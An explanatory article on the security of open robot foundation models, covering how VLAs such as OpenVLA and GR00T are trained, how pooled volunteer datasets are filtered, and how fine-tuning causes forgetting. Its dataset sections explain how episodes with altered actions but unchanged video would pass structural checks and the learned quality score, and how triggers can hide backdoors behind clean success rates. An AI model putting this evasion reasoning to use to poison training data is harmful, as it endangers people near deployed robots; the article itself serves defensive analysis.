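# Security risks of shared training datasets and fine-tuning in open robot foundation models

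## How an open robot foundation model is built

A robot foundation model is a neural network that can control several kinds of robot, perform many tasks, and be adapted to new ones. Most are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and output robot movements. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone can then download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and continue training it.

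Developers usually start an open robot foundation model from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to connect pictures with words. They train it on recordings of robots at work and release the result. Users then fine-tune it for their own robot and task. At every step, people rely on data, weights or code from others they have usually never met, and most of the security problems of open robot models start with those inputs.

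### The parts of OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a good example of this process because its developers documented it closely. A team from Stanford, UC Berkeley, the Toyota Research Institute and other institutions described it in *OpenVLA* (2024). Newer models outperform it, but it still matters for security. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), found that most published attacks and defences use OpenVLA as their main target.

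The model's backbone is Prismatic-7B, a pretrained vision-language model. Its two image encoders each convert every small patch of the camera image into a list of numbers. SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text, mostly captures what things are, while DINOv2, which learned from images alone, adds spatial detail. The two lists for each patch are joined end to end and passed to a projector, a small two-layer network that converts them into the form in which a language model receives words. The language model, Llama 2 7B, then processes the patches and the instruction as a single sequence. The encoders have about 600 million parameters in total, and Llama 2 has about 7 billion.

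What a backbone learns before robot training still affects what the robot does. *OpenVLA* reports early trials of several backbones, each trained on robot data and tested on tasks where the scene held several objects and the instruction named one. The model built on LLaVA beat the one built on IDEFICS-1 by 35 percentage points. The model built on Prismatic beat the LLaVA model by roughly 10 points on both single-object and multi-object tasks.

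A language model outputs text, but a robot arm needs seven numbers per step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The team divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins and reused the 256 least-used tokens (word fragments) in Llama's vocabulary to represent them. If the hand moved at most two centimetres either way per step, a bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. Each range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the training data, so that a few extreme recordings cannot widen the bins. At each step, the model outputs seven of these tokens, and a lookup converts them back into a movement.

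### Learning by imitation

OpenVLA learned which tokens to output by behaviour cloning: training a model to reproduce the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. A demonstration, or episode, is one recorded performance of a task, with its images, robot state, actions and instruction. The team used 970,000 of them from Open X-Embodiment, a collection that pools more than 70 datasets. Training makes a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For a single demonstration the behaviour-cloning loss, which Li and colleagues give in more compact notation, is

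$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(a_1 \mid h_1, l) - \log p_\theta(a_2 \mid h_2, l) - \dots - \log p_\theta(a_T \mid h_T, l)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *l* for the instruction. The demonstration has *T* time steps, and the sum has one term for each. The recorded action at step 1 is *a*₁, and *h*₁ is everything the cameras and sensors recorded up to then (OpenVLA uses only the current image). Later steps follow the same pattern. The model assigns the recorded action a probability of *p*_θ(*a*₁ | *h*₁, *l*). The negative logarithm of this probability is zero when the probability is 1 and rises steeply as the probability shrinks. A probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the average of this sum over all the demonstrations in the dataset.

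Under this formula, the recorded action counts as correct even if it was unsafe or unsuccessful. If a recording shows an arm knocking over a cup, training pushes the model towards knocking over cups in similar scenes. Repeated passes through the data strengthen this effect. Language models usually train for one or two passes, but *OpenVLA* used 27 because performance on real robots kept rising until the model predicted more than 95% of the action tokens correctly.

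### Continuous movements and action chunks

Producing tokens one at a time is slow. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports that OpenVLA takes 0.33 seconds to produce a single action on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). That is three actions a second, while a two-armed robot may need 25 to 50. Many newer models therefore have a separate action head, which turns the backbone's internal representation into movement commands in the form of ordinary decimal numbers.

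The head can be very simple. Kim and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's output layer with a small network that predicts the numbers directly, and trained it to keep the average absolute difference from the recorded action small. The models pi-0 and pi-0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, use a method called flow matching instead. In training, the recorded action gets mixed with random noise, and the head learns which way to shift the mixture to recover the action. In operation the head starts from pure noise and shifts it, step by step, into a movement that fits the images and the instruction, a procedure that *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) sets out for both models. The loss, as it stands in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) but with some letters changed to avoid a clash with the formula above, is

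$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\left\| v_\theta(x_u, u, c) - (x_1 - x_0) \right\|^2, \qquad x_u = u\,x_1 + (1-u)\,x_0$$

where *x*₁ is the recorded action, *x*₀ is random noise, *u* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all action), *c* is the backbone's representation of the images and instruction, and *v*_θ is the direction that the head predicts. The average 𝔼 runs over recordings, noise and values of *u*. A squared distance has replaced the logarithm, but the target is still whatever the demonstrator did. A model with a flow-matching head depends on its recordings just as much as OpenVLA does.

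Either kind of head usually predicts an action chunk, which is a run of several future steps, all at once. Kim and colleagues used chunks of 8 steps in simulation and 25 on a real two-armed robot. Using 8-step chunks and computing all the numbers in parallel made action generation 26 times faster, and success rates also rose. But a robot that carries out a whole chunk before taking a new picture can't see what changes in the meantime. At 25 steps per second, a 25-step chunk lasts one second. Li and colleagues list this gap among the weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

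### Models in use in late 2026

In July 2026 NVIDIA named three model families that users train and evaluate in LeRobot, the open-source robotics library of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face: its own GR00T, along with Pi and SmolVLA. *EmbodiedMidtrain* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two Pi models use Google's PaliGemma as their backbone. Li and colleagues list pi-0.5 as closed, but *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* describes fine-tuning it in October 2026. GR00T N1.7 has 3 billion parameters and a flow-matching head. NVIDIA writes that the model's backbone is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, which has the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL.

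Several research models also use Qwen3-VL as their backbone, including the one in *VLAFlow* (2026), the main test model in *What Matters for World Modeling*, and four of the six models covered in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026). A fault in one popular backbone could therefore reach many robot models from otherwise unconnected developers.

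GR00T 2, the newest model, departs from the VLA pattern by predicting video of the next few seconds together with the movements that would lead to what it shows. NVIDIA built it on Cosmos, its simulation platform. Docca's *Practice Makes Precise* (2026) announced the model for NVIDIA on 9 November. Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reported that Jim Fan, NVIDIA's robotics director, had promised to release the weights in December 2026. On 1 December, NVIDIA again presented GR00T 2 as an open model.

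### Robot training and task fine-tuning

Two different groups train a VLA. In robot training, a company or a large research group trains the backbone on pooled demonstrations to produce a base VLA. For OpenVLA, this took 14 days on 64 A100s, or 21,500 GPU-hours. In task fine-tuning, a user adapts the released model to one robot and a few tasks. *OpenVLA* reports fine-tuning on 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, which took 5 to 15 hours on eight A100s, or at most 120 GPU-hours. Methods such as LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, need even less compute.

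A tutorial from NVIDIA shows how a user can fine-tune GR00T N1.7. The user sets up a simulated humanoid robot at a shelf, steers it with a virtual-reality headset, and records 400 demonstrations of moving an apple onto a plate. The user then converts the recordings to LeRobot's file format and trains the model on a single GPU. Training updates the image encoder, the projector and the action head but leaves the language model unchanged. NVIDIA did the same with 402 demonstrations on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid and released the result as *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026). GR00T 2 needs less data from the user. Infobae reports that it was fine-tuned on five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of robot data, in about 30 minutes on one gaming graphics card. The average success rate was 95%, but NVIDIA had chosen the 50 test tasks from those on which the model already exceeded 80%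 success after five demonstrations.

A cautious user could skip the first stage and train a bare backbone on trusted recordings alone. *OpenVLA* tested this approach by fine-tuning Prismatic directly on the target tasks, and the result performed worse than the version that had gone through robot training. A few hundred of a user's own demonstrations are enough only because the model has already been trained on other people's.

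This division of labour has exceptions, because NVIDIA and volunteers also publish versions of GR00T N1.7 that they have already fine-tuned. One volunteer's checkpoint on Hugging Face, titled *GR00T N1.7*, is NVIDIA's base model fine-tuned on demonstrations from the Allen Institute for AI to control a pair of YAM robot arms. Anyone who installs it relies on NVIDIA, the institute and the volunteer.

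### What a user inherits with a checkpoint

A downloaded checkpoint is shaped by everything used to build it, but the user can inspect only some of those components. The table lists the main ones and how much the developers of OpenVLA and GR00T N1.7 disclose about each. The GR00T column draws partly on a copy of NVIDIA's model card that a user reposted on Hugging Face.

| Component | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
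|---|---|---|
| Web data behind the backbone | Undisclosed for SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2; the roughly 1 million samples that joined them into Prismatic come from open datasets | Not listed on the card |
| Backbone weights | Public | Public |
| Robot demonstrations | Public, with a list of datasets and their proportions | 13 datasets, without names |
| Training code | Public | Public for fine-tuning |
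| Adapters (small sets of added weights from an earlier fine-tuning, for example with LoRA) | Up to whoever publishes them | Up to whoever publishes them |

The weights come with small supporting files. The YAM checkpoint includes a file of statistics that the software uses to convert the model's outputs into joint positions, so the arm's movements depend on these statistics as well as on the weights.

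In practice, an "open" robot model is one with open weights. Users can run and modify it, but often cannot find out what data it was trained on. Even OpenVLA, one of the most open of these models, is built on SigLIP, DINOv2 and Llama 2, whose makers did not release their training data. For GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA gives totals of about 32,000 hours of real demonstrations and first-person human video, plus about 8,000 hours of simulation. NVIDIA (2026) specifies 20,854 hours of human video. For the first GR00T model, in 2025, NVIDIA released a subset of the training data. According to Infobae, GR00T 2 was trained on 402,730 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours of work with hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours of remotely operated robots. NVIDIA has published 100,000 hours of the head-camera video, about a quarter of the total.

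### LIBERO and the clean success rate

Most experiments on attacks and defences use LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks. It has 130 tasks, but researchers mostly use four suites of ten. According to Kim and colleagues, these test whether a simulated Franka Panda arm can cope with new layouts (LIBERO-Spatial), different objects (LIBERO-Object), different goals (LIBERO-Goal) and longer sequences of steps (LIBERO-Long). Each suite supplies 500 demonstrations for fine-tuning. Du and colleagues, who call the long suite LIBERO-10 and rate it the hardest, run 50 trials per task, or 500 for a suite of ten.

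The clean success rate is the share of trials in which a model completes its task under normal conditions, with no trigger present. A trigger is a word, object or visual pattern that sets off hidden behaviour. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA scored 76.5% with its original fine-tuning method and 97.1% with the faster one that Kim and colleagues developed, while pi-0 scored 94.2%. These scores are flattering, because Kim and colleagues tested several checkpoints from each run and reported the best. On real robots, the original OpenVLA typically succeeded less than 90% of the time. At a true success rate of 97%, a result from 500 trials has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

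For security, the larger limitation is the definition of the clean success rate, which counts only trials without a trigger. A model with hidden behaviour can therefore score as well as one without it.

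## Shared robot datasets and the checks they pass

Robot demonstrations are scarce because somebody has to operate a robot to make each one, and the web has very few camera images matched to motor commands. A single laboratory's recordings also tend to cover one type of arm and a few rooms. Developers therefore pool recordings from many laboratories and, increasingly, from volunteers. They check the pooled data before training on it, mostly to see whether it will produce a capable model. Few of the checks test whether the data is genuine.

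### Why developers pool data

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pooling datasets improved a model's performance on a Google robot. The tasks required skills that were missing from the Google robot's own data but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different arm, the WidowX. A model trained only on the Google robot's data succeeded in 27.3% of trials. The same model trained on data from nine kinds of arm succeeded in 75.8%. Leaving Bridge out of the training data lowered this to 42.8%, so much of the gain came from another laboratory's recordings of a different robot.

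That model had 55 billion parameters. A smaller model, with 35 million, did worse on each of two large datasets when trained on the pooled data than when trained on that dataset alone.

The experiment measured only useful skills, but it gives some reason to think that faulty or malicious behaviour could also reach robots the contributor has never used.

### What one demonstration contains

The DROID dataset (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) contains about 76,000 successful demonstrations. An average episode lasts about 17 seconds, or roughly 250 time steps at 15 steps per second. Each step includes images from three stereo cameras, the positions and velocities of the arm's seven joints, its hand and its gripper, and the operator's command.

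Each episode as a whole also has up to three written instructions, calibration data for the two external cameras, a success label, the type of room, the name of the building and the collector's user ID. The building name and user ID help trace an episode but also raise privacy questions.

These fields come from different sources. Sensors supply the images and joint readings, and the collector decides whether the attempt succeeded. Crowd workers on a labelling platform write the instructions. GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, picks the room type from a single image. Someone falsifying an episode could start with any of these fields, and checking one does little to verify the others.

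### How RLDS and LeRobot combine different robots

Training software needs recordings in a common format so that it can read them all in the same way. Open X-Embodiment uses RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), which allows different numbers of cameras and different kinds of action. LeRobot's format stores robot states and actions in tables and camera images as video. It also records the task description, robot type, sensors and frame rate.

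*MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), a set of simulated tasks that test a robot model's memory, comes in RLDS and LeRobot formats. The RLDS version stores the camera frames as still images and includes a reward for each step. The LeRobot version compresses the frames into video and omits the rewards.

Conversion makes it harder to confirm where data came from. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can show that two copies are identical, but a converted file's checksum will not match the original's. Third parties often do the converting. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues report in *LeRobot* (2026) that volunteers converted datasets from the Franka Panda, the xArm and other robots that the library does not directly support. Panda datasets are the most popular, with about 1.9 million downloads. Hugging Face offers a copy of DROID under LeRobot's account. A user who wants a university's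 recordings may therefore be downloading someone else's version of them.

Datasets in a shared format can also use the same numbers to mean different things. O'Neill and colleagues picked one camera view per dataset and reduced every action to seven numbers, which they scaled separately for each dataset. They did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers stand for positions in some datasets and velocities in others, so the same seven numbers can move two robots very differently.

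Fang, Duan and colleagues handle these differences in MolmoAct2, an open VLA from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, by adding a phrase naming the robot and the type of control to each training example (*MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment*, 2026). Anyone searching a pool of datasets for suspicious movements would need the same information for each one, because a value that is harmless in one dataset could be dangerous in another.

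### Pools from known laboratories

O'Neill and colleagues built Open X-Embodiment from 60 existing datasets, which came from 34 laboratories and covered 22 kinds of robot. The laboratories had worked independently, each with its own equipment and practices.

DROID is more uniform. Fifty people at 13 institutions collected it over a year, using the same model of arm, the same cameras and the same software. For each episode, the software picked a task at random from a list the collector had entered for that scene, so that collectors would not favour easy tasks. The release also includes about 16,000 attempts that collectors marked unsuccessful.

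Collectors made honest mistakes despite careful organisation. The software logged 2,080 different scenes, but Khazatsky and colleagues cut the number to 564 after reviewing them, because some collectors had mislabelled a scene change and others had returned to a scene they had used before.

Knowing which laboratory a dataset came from also doesn't always tell you who operated the robots. RoboTurk, one of the datasets in Open X-Embodiment, consists of crowdsourced demonstrations. It can influence a model more than its size suggests, because developers decide how often training draws on each dataset. In *Open-Source Multimodal Moxin Models with Moxin-VLM and Moxin-VLA*, Zhao, Akbari and colleagues (2025) gave RoboTurk and BridgeData V2 2.47% each of their training mixture. Khazatsky and colleagues count 2,100 episodes in RoboTurk and 60,100 in BridgeData V2. If Zhao and colleagues used both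 datasets in full, an average RoboTurk episode had about 29 times the weight of an average BridgeData V2 episode.

### Pools from volunteers

Many volunteers use the SO-100 or SO-101, partly 3D-printed arms that cost about €225. According to Cadene and colleagues, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format by September 2025, and more than half came from these two arms. The datasets from these arms are small, averaging 15 episodes each, compared with nearly 1,600 for a Panda dataset.

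Developers train models on selections of these datasets. *SmolVLA* (June 2025) used 481 community datasets, with 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames, selected by robot type, number of episodes, frame coverage and general quality. The labels needed a lot of work. For example, a camera named "laptop" might look down from above, sit to one side or be attached to the robot's wrist, so the researchers sorted the camera views by hand.

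The number of robotics datasets of all kinds on Hugging Face grew from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). LeRobot's account now also offers a collection called community_dataset_v3, though its listing doesn't include the number of episodes.

### Quality checks and integrity checks

A quality check tests whether data is useful for training, while an integrity check tests whether data is what its contributor says it is. A contributor might say that an episode shows a person operating an SO-100 to pick up a cube, and that nobody has edited the recording. A fake recording can still pass a quality check, and an authentic one can fail it if the operator was clumsy.

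For MolmoAct2, Fang and colleagues selected 1,222 public community datasets from 377 users, with 38,059 episodes and about 184 hours of recordings. These datasets supply 27% of the examples in the model's first stage of robot training. Another 27% comes from 720 hours of recordings the project collected on two-armed YAM robots under strict rules. An hour of community recordings therefore appears about four times as often in this stage as an hour of the project's own.

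Every dataset in the selection had passed four filters: a check of the file structure, the removal of evaluation sets, a licence check and a learned quality score.

The software's structural check confirms that a dataset has the required fields, that its actions and robot states have a valid form, and that no sample is corrupt. This catches damaged files and careless edits, such as ones that leave values missing. It does not detect false numbers in the correct form, so a recording that a program generated without any robot could pass.

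Many users upload evaluation sets, which are recordings of a trained model being tested, and most of these make poor demonstrations. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) published 3,118 such test runs, of which 73.4% were failures. A filter that relies on labels will remove these sets if contributors label them honestly, but it will let through a model's movements that are presented as human demonstrations.

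The licence check, which also covers the version of the code behind a dataset, could reveal carelessly copied restricted data if the original licence was still attached. But the uploader chooses the dataset's licence label, and an attacker has good reason to choose a permissive one.

**The learned score.** The last filter is the only one of the four that judges what happens in the recording. It uses TOPReward, a method from Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*. A pretrained vision-language model receives the video and a statement that it shows a robot completing the given instruction. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True":

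$$r = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video}, \text{instruction})$$

A score of zero means complete certainty, and lower scores mean more doubt. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 150 successful LeRobot episodes. With the correct instructions, the average score was −1.68, equivalent to a probability of about 19%. With instructions from other tasks, it fell to −5.04, or about 0.6%. The method can therefore detect many mismatches between text and video.

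It can also detect failed attempts. A more elaborate version of the score ranked a random successful episode above a random failed one 96.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable for small objects and precise alignment, where the model may not distinguish success from a near miss.

The main security gap is that the score depends only on the video and the text, not on the recorded actions, which are what a VLA learns to copy. If somebody changed the actions but not the video, the score would stay the same. The altered data would also pass the structural check as long as the new numbers had a valid form.

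The filter also samples very few episodes. Fang and colleagues averaged the scores of three episodes per dataset and kept the dataset if the average was above a threshold. That covers less than 10% of the episodes in the final selection. An average dataset has 31 episodes. If three of them were bad and the software chose three at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones would be

$$\frac{28}{31} \times \frac{27}{30} \times \frac{26}{29} \approx 0.73$$

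or 73%. Even when the sample includes a bad episode, two good ones can pull the average back up.

The filter is a fairly strict quality check. It removed 438 of 1,660 datasets, or 26%. Fang and colleagues set the threshold at the average score of datasets that people had inspected and found good, so even some of those may well fall below it.

### Automatic rewriting of instructions

Volunteers often leave the instruction blank or write something useless. The SmolVLA team found placeholders such as "task desc" and single words such as "Hold" and "Up". They gave a vision-language model each dataset's original instruction and sample frames, and asked it to describe the action in a short sentence.

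Fang and colleagues did the same with a larger model and 12 frames from each working camera. To make the instructions more varied, they also asked for each one to have a random length of 5 to 25 words. The share of unique instructions in the community data rose from 1.5% to 34%.

As a result, the model usually trains on words that the contributor did not write. This could weaken an attack that depends on a particular word or phrase, because the new sentence may leave it out. But both teams introduced rewriting to improve quality, and it does not guarantee protection from such attacks. The rewriting model takes the contributor's text as input, so it may repeat a suspicious word or a false description. A contributor could also write text to manipulate the rewriting model. Rewriting also leaves the images and actions unchanged.

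Using a model to rewrite labels can also hide evidence of a problem. Suppose a contributor labels a video of a robot opening a drawer as "close the drawer". Correcting the label makes the episode more useful for training, but it also removes the mismatch that might have led somebody to examine the contributor's other uploads. Developers can avoid this by keeping the original label alongside the new one.

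DROID's instructions are a better check on the collector's honesty, because up to three crowd workers describe each episode independently. If their descriptions don't match the task the collector entered, the episode can be investigated.

### An accident and a deliberate fake

The table shows how two episodes with the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" would probably fare under each check. In the first, a volunteer knocks the cup over, doesn't notice that the recording is still running, and uploads it by mistake. In the second, the video shows the cup reaching the shelf, but the contributor has deliberately changed some of the recorded actions. The last row is an integrity check that MolmoAct2's four filters do not include. It compares the episode with a copy that the recording software digitally signed at the time.

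| Check | Cup knocked over by accident | Actions changed on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| File structure | Passes | Passes |
| Removal of evaluation sets | Passes | Passes |
| Licence | Passes | Passes |
| Learned score, if the episode is sampled | Probably a low score | Probably a high score |
| Comparison with a signed original | Passes | Fails |

A quality score detects accidental errors in a dataset but misses faked data. A signed copy detects faked data but not accidental errors, so a developer who wants to catch both needs both checks.

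Some datasets already include information that would help with an integrity check. *Rollout then Recycle* labels each episode with its source, either a human operator or a particular model, and names the exact checkpoint for every test run. These labels are useful, but they are the publisher's own statements. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* also includes the random seeds that set up each simulated scene, so another researcher could in principle recreate the scene, replay the recorded actions and see whether the task succeeds. Researchers cannot recreate a real scene, such as a volunteer's kitchen table, that precisely.

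A digital signature does not reveal the intention of the person who made a recording. An attacker could operate a real robot, deliberately demonstrate harmful behaviour and upload the unedited recording. The signature would be valid because the file is exactly what the robot recorded. It could still show which other episodes came from the same source, so if one turned out to be malicious, a developer could remove them all and retrain the model.

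## What fine-tuning changes in the model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new demonstrations, usually with a loss that measures only how closely the model matches the recorded actions. Whether the model keeps its other abilities, such as recognising objects or answering questions, depends largely on which weights the training can change. Developers make this choice when they turn a vision-language model into a base VLA, and users make it again when they adapt that VLA to a task. Fine-tuning might overwrite faults in a downloaded checkpoint, but it could also overwrite safety-related behaviour.

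### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

In full fine-tuning, the software gives the model a batch of recorded situations and compares the actions the model predicts with the recorded ones. For every weight, it calculates whether an increase or a decrease would reduce the error. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process with another batch, often tens of thousands of times. This takes a lot of memory because the software has to store extra numbers for each weight it trains.

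LoRA needs much less. It leaves each original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a common size in OpenVLA's language model, holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, *B* is 4,096 × 32 and *A* is 32 × 4,096, so training adjusts 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the original number. One of the two matrices starts as all zeros, so *W'* equals *W* at first. After training, the user can publish *B* and *A* on their own as an adapter, or add their product to *W* and publish an ordinary checkpoint.

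Training few weights can still change behaviour a lot. The product *BA* has as many entries as *W*, so all 16.8 million weights can shift. The rank limits the change to 32 independent directions but does not limit its size. Developers also tend to apply LoRA in every layer, and each layer processes the altered output of the one before.

Models fine-tuned with LoRA vary widely in how much of their original ability they lose. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small VLA with rank-64 LoRA. Within 10,000 training steps, it lost 94% of its original accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about objects and their positions in photographs. In *VLA-GSE*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found very little loss when they applied LoRA to the larger Qwen3-VL-4B. Size may explain part of the difference,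 though the tests and training settings also differed. The small model's representations are only 896 numbers wide, so a rank-64 pair of LoRA matrices has 14% as many weights as the square matrix it modifies.

Jiang and colleagues measured both robots' task success and general knowledge. In the table, MMMU contains college-level questions about images, and DocVQA contains questions about scanned documents. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with changes such as new camera angles, lighting and wording.

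| Version of Qwen3-VL-4B | MMMU | DocVQA | LIBERO-Plus success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before robot training | 53.2 | 95.3 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.6 | 55.1 | 74.9% |
| LoRA | 51.8 | 94.1 | 69.2% |
| VLA-GSE | 51.1 | 92.8 | 81.2% |

LoRA kept nearly all of the general knowledge, but its success rate on robot tasks was almost six points lower. On a real arm it also did slightly worse than full fine-tuning, at 61.7% against 65.8%. VLA-GSE, the team's own variant of LoRA, adds several pairs of small matrices to each weight matrix. One pair is always active, and the input determines which of the others are used. VLA-GSE did better than full fine-tuning on the robot tasks and kept about as much knowledge as LoRA, so a developer does not always have to choose between robot performance and general knowledge.

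### New action heads and frozen backbones

Kim and colleagues' faster fine-tuning method, OpenVLA-OFT, gives OpenVLA a new head that predicts a whole action chunk at once. Developers can train the backbone in different ways alongside such a head. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained every weight of a model with an OFT-style head, while Jiang and colleagues trained the head fully and the backbone only through small added matrices. The choice matters because a new head starts with random weights, so its first errors are large, and training passes the resulting corrections back into the backbone. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Actions as Language* that this can damage what the backbone has already learned.

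Freezing the backbone prevents such damage because training updates only the head and leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. However, the robot often performs worse. On LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with reworded instructions and rearranged objects, Dalal and colleagues measured 43.1% success with a frozen backbone and 61.0% with ordinary LoRA training. Huang and colleagues traced most of the problem to freezing the language model. Success on 90 LIBERO tasks fell from 83% to 29% when they froze only the language model, but rose to 92% when they froze only the image encoders.

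NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 is an exception. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that it averaged more than 90% on three LIBERO suites with its whole backbone frozen. This is probably because GR00T had already gone through robot training, while the other two teams started from vision-language models that had never controlled a robot.

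### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model is trained on new, narrower data. It happens because the same weights support many abilities. A change that improves a gripper movement may also disturb the model's ability to name what the gripper is holding, and a training loss computed only on actions does not correct that.

*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme drop. After training on robot data alone, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a named object appears in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

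Yu and colleagues also tried co-training, the most common remedy, in which the developer mixes robot demonstrations with ordinary images and questions. The demonstrations train the model to predict actions, the questions train it to predict written answers, and both update the same backbone. They mixed the two kinds of data one to one, but scores on POPE and three other tests declined as training went on.

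Published robot models show similar losses. Hancock and colleagues ran OpenVLA on 12 tests of image understanding, and it scored zero on ten. Its backbone, Prismatic, had scored well above zero on all 12. Pi-0.5 scored 4.6 on DocVQA even though its developers had used co-training. Much of the damage therefore seems to happen during robot training, before a user downloads the model.

Fine-tuning does not always cause a total collapse. Jiang and colleagues fully fine-tuned a backbone from the same family that Yu and colleagues used, and it kept more than half of its DocVQA score. Its score of 55.1 is very unlikely to be the result of guessing, because DocVQA requires written answers.

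### What a score near zero shows

A model can score near zero on a test because it has lost the knowledge, or because it no longer gives answers in the form the test expects. This matters for security because if the knowledge is still there, the ability might return after a little more training.

The POPE result suggests a problem with the form of the model's answers. POPE uses yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, so random guessing would score about 50%. An accuracy of 0.04% would mean that the model almost never gave a usable answer. Some evaluations instead report POPE as an F1 score, which would also be zero for a model that always answered "no". In either case, the score reveals little about what the model can still recognise. Yu and colleagues report no check of this, which could be done by ignoring the model's written output and comparing the probabilities it assigns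 to "yes" and "no".

Hancock and colleagues' results contain similar signs. MolmoAct, the predecessor of MolmoAct2, scored 58.7 on DocVQA but only 2.0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams where guessing would give about 25. OpenVLA scored zero on the English version of the MMBench test and 43.0 on the Chinese version. An error in the scoring might explain that gap, but lost visual knowledge would not.

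In examples from *PriorVLA* (2026), a base VLA answered simple questions about images coherently but produced unreadable text after full fine-tuning. *LangForce* (2026) describes an explanation from an earlier project, ChatVLA, called "spurious forgetting", in which robot training overwrites the links between images and text. On this view, the model may still recognise an object but be unable to name it.

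Researchers can distinguish between the two explanations by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal representations. If the probe can identify an object from these representations, they still contain information about the object, even if the model fails to name it.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applied this method to pi-0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which often reached for the wrong object. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning, so the models had the information but did not reliably act on it. The result is weak evidence about the models' wider knowledge, because the probes examined the representation of the instruction, which already contains the object's name.

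Two other studies found signs of real loss using tests that do not depend on the model's ability to write an answer. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) found that probes sorting everyday photographs into ten classes worked better on image encoders trained with a protective method than on encoders fine-tuned directly on robot data. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) followed pi-0 through fine-tuning and found that training on actions alone gradually broke up the grouping of similar tasks in its representations. The better this grouping survived, the better the robot tended to do in unfamiliar situations.

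The evidence suggests that robot training removes some of the structure in a model's representations and also leaves some information in place that the model no longer uses. A score of zero on a question-answering test cannot show how much of each has happened.

### Robot skills that return quickly

The continual-learning study, from March 2026, appears to contradict these findings. It trained models on the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite, one after another, and checked how well they still did on the earlier ones. Its main method was experience replay, which mixed a random sample of recorded time steps from each old task into the training for the next.

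They measured forgetting as the average drop in success on a task while the model learned later ones:

$$F_k = \frac{(s - r_{k+1}) + (s - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (s - r_K)}{K-k}$$

*F*ₖ is the forgetting of task *k*, and *K* is the number of tasks. The success rate on task *k* is *s* just after the model learns it, and *r*ⱼ after the model learns a later task *j*. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time at first, 60% after learning one more task, and 30% after learning another. The drops from the original rate are 30 and 60 points, so the average drop is 45 points. The table gives the results for LIBERO-Object, averaged over the tasks. A negative number means the model improved on the old tasks.

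| Time steps kept per old task | Pi-0 | GR00T N1.5 | Three small models without robot pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 points | 75 points | – |
| 10 (0.2% of the data) | 51 | 75 | 37 to 70 |
| 100 (2%) | 4 | 12 | 38 to 43 |
| 1,000 (20%) | −1 | 2 | 3 to 13 |

The pretrained models resisted forgetting only when they were also trained on some old data. Just 2% of the data, or about one demonstration, was enough, but the harder LIBERO-Long suite required more. GR00T still lost 53 points there with 100 time steps per old task.

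Even skills that seemed lost were easy to recover. After pi-0 had learned a new task, the researchers took its backbone and retrained the model on the previous task with all the original data. It regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the steps it had first needed, while a small model took 33% to 187%. Pi-0 may have relearned quickly partly because the tasks are similar, since every LIBERO-Object task involves putting a grocery item in a basket. But pi-0 had also trained on similar tasks before it first learned most of them, so similarity alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

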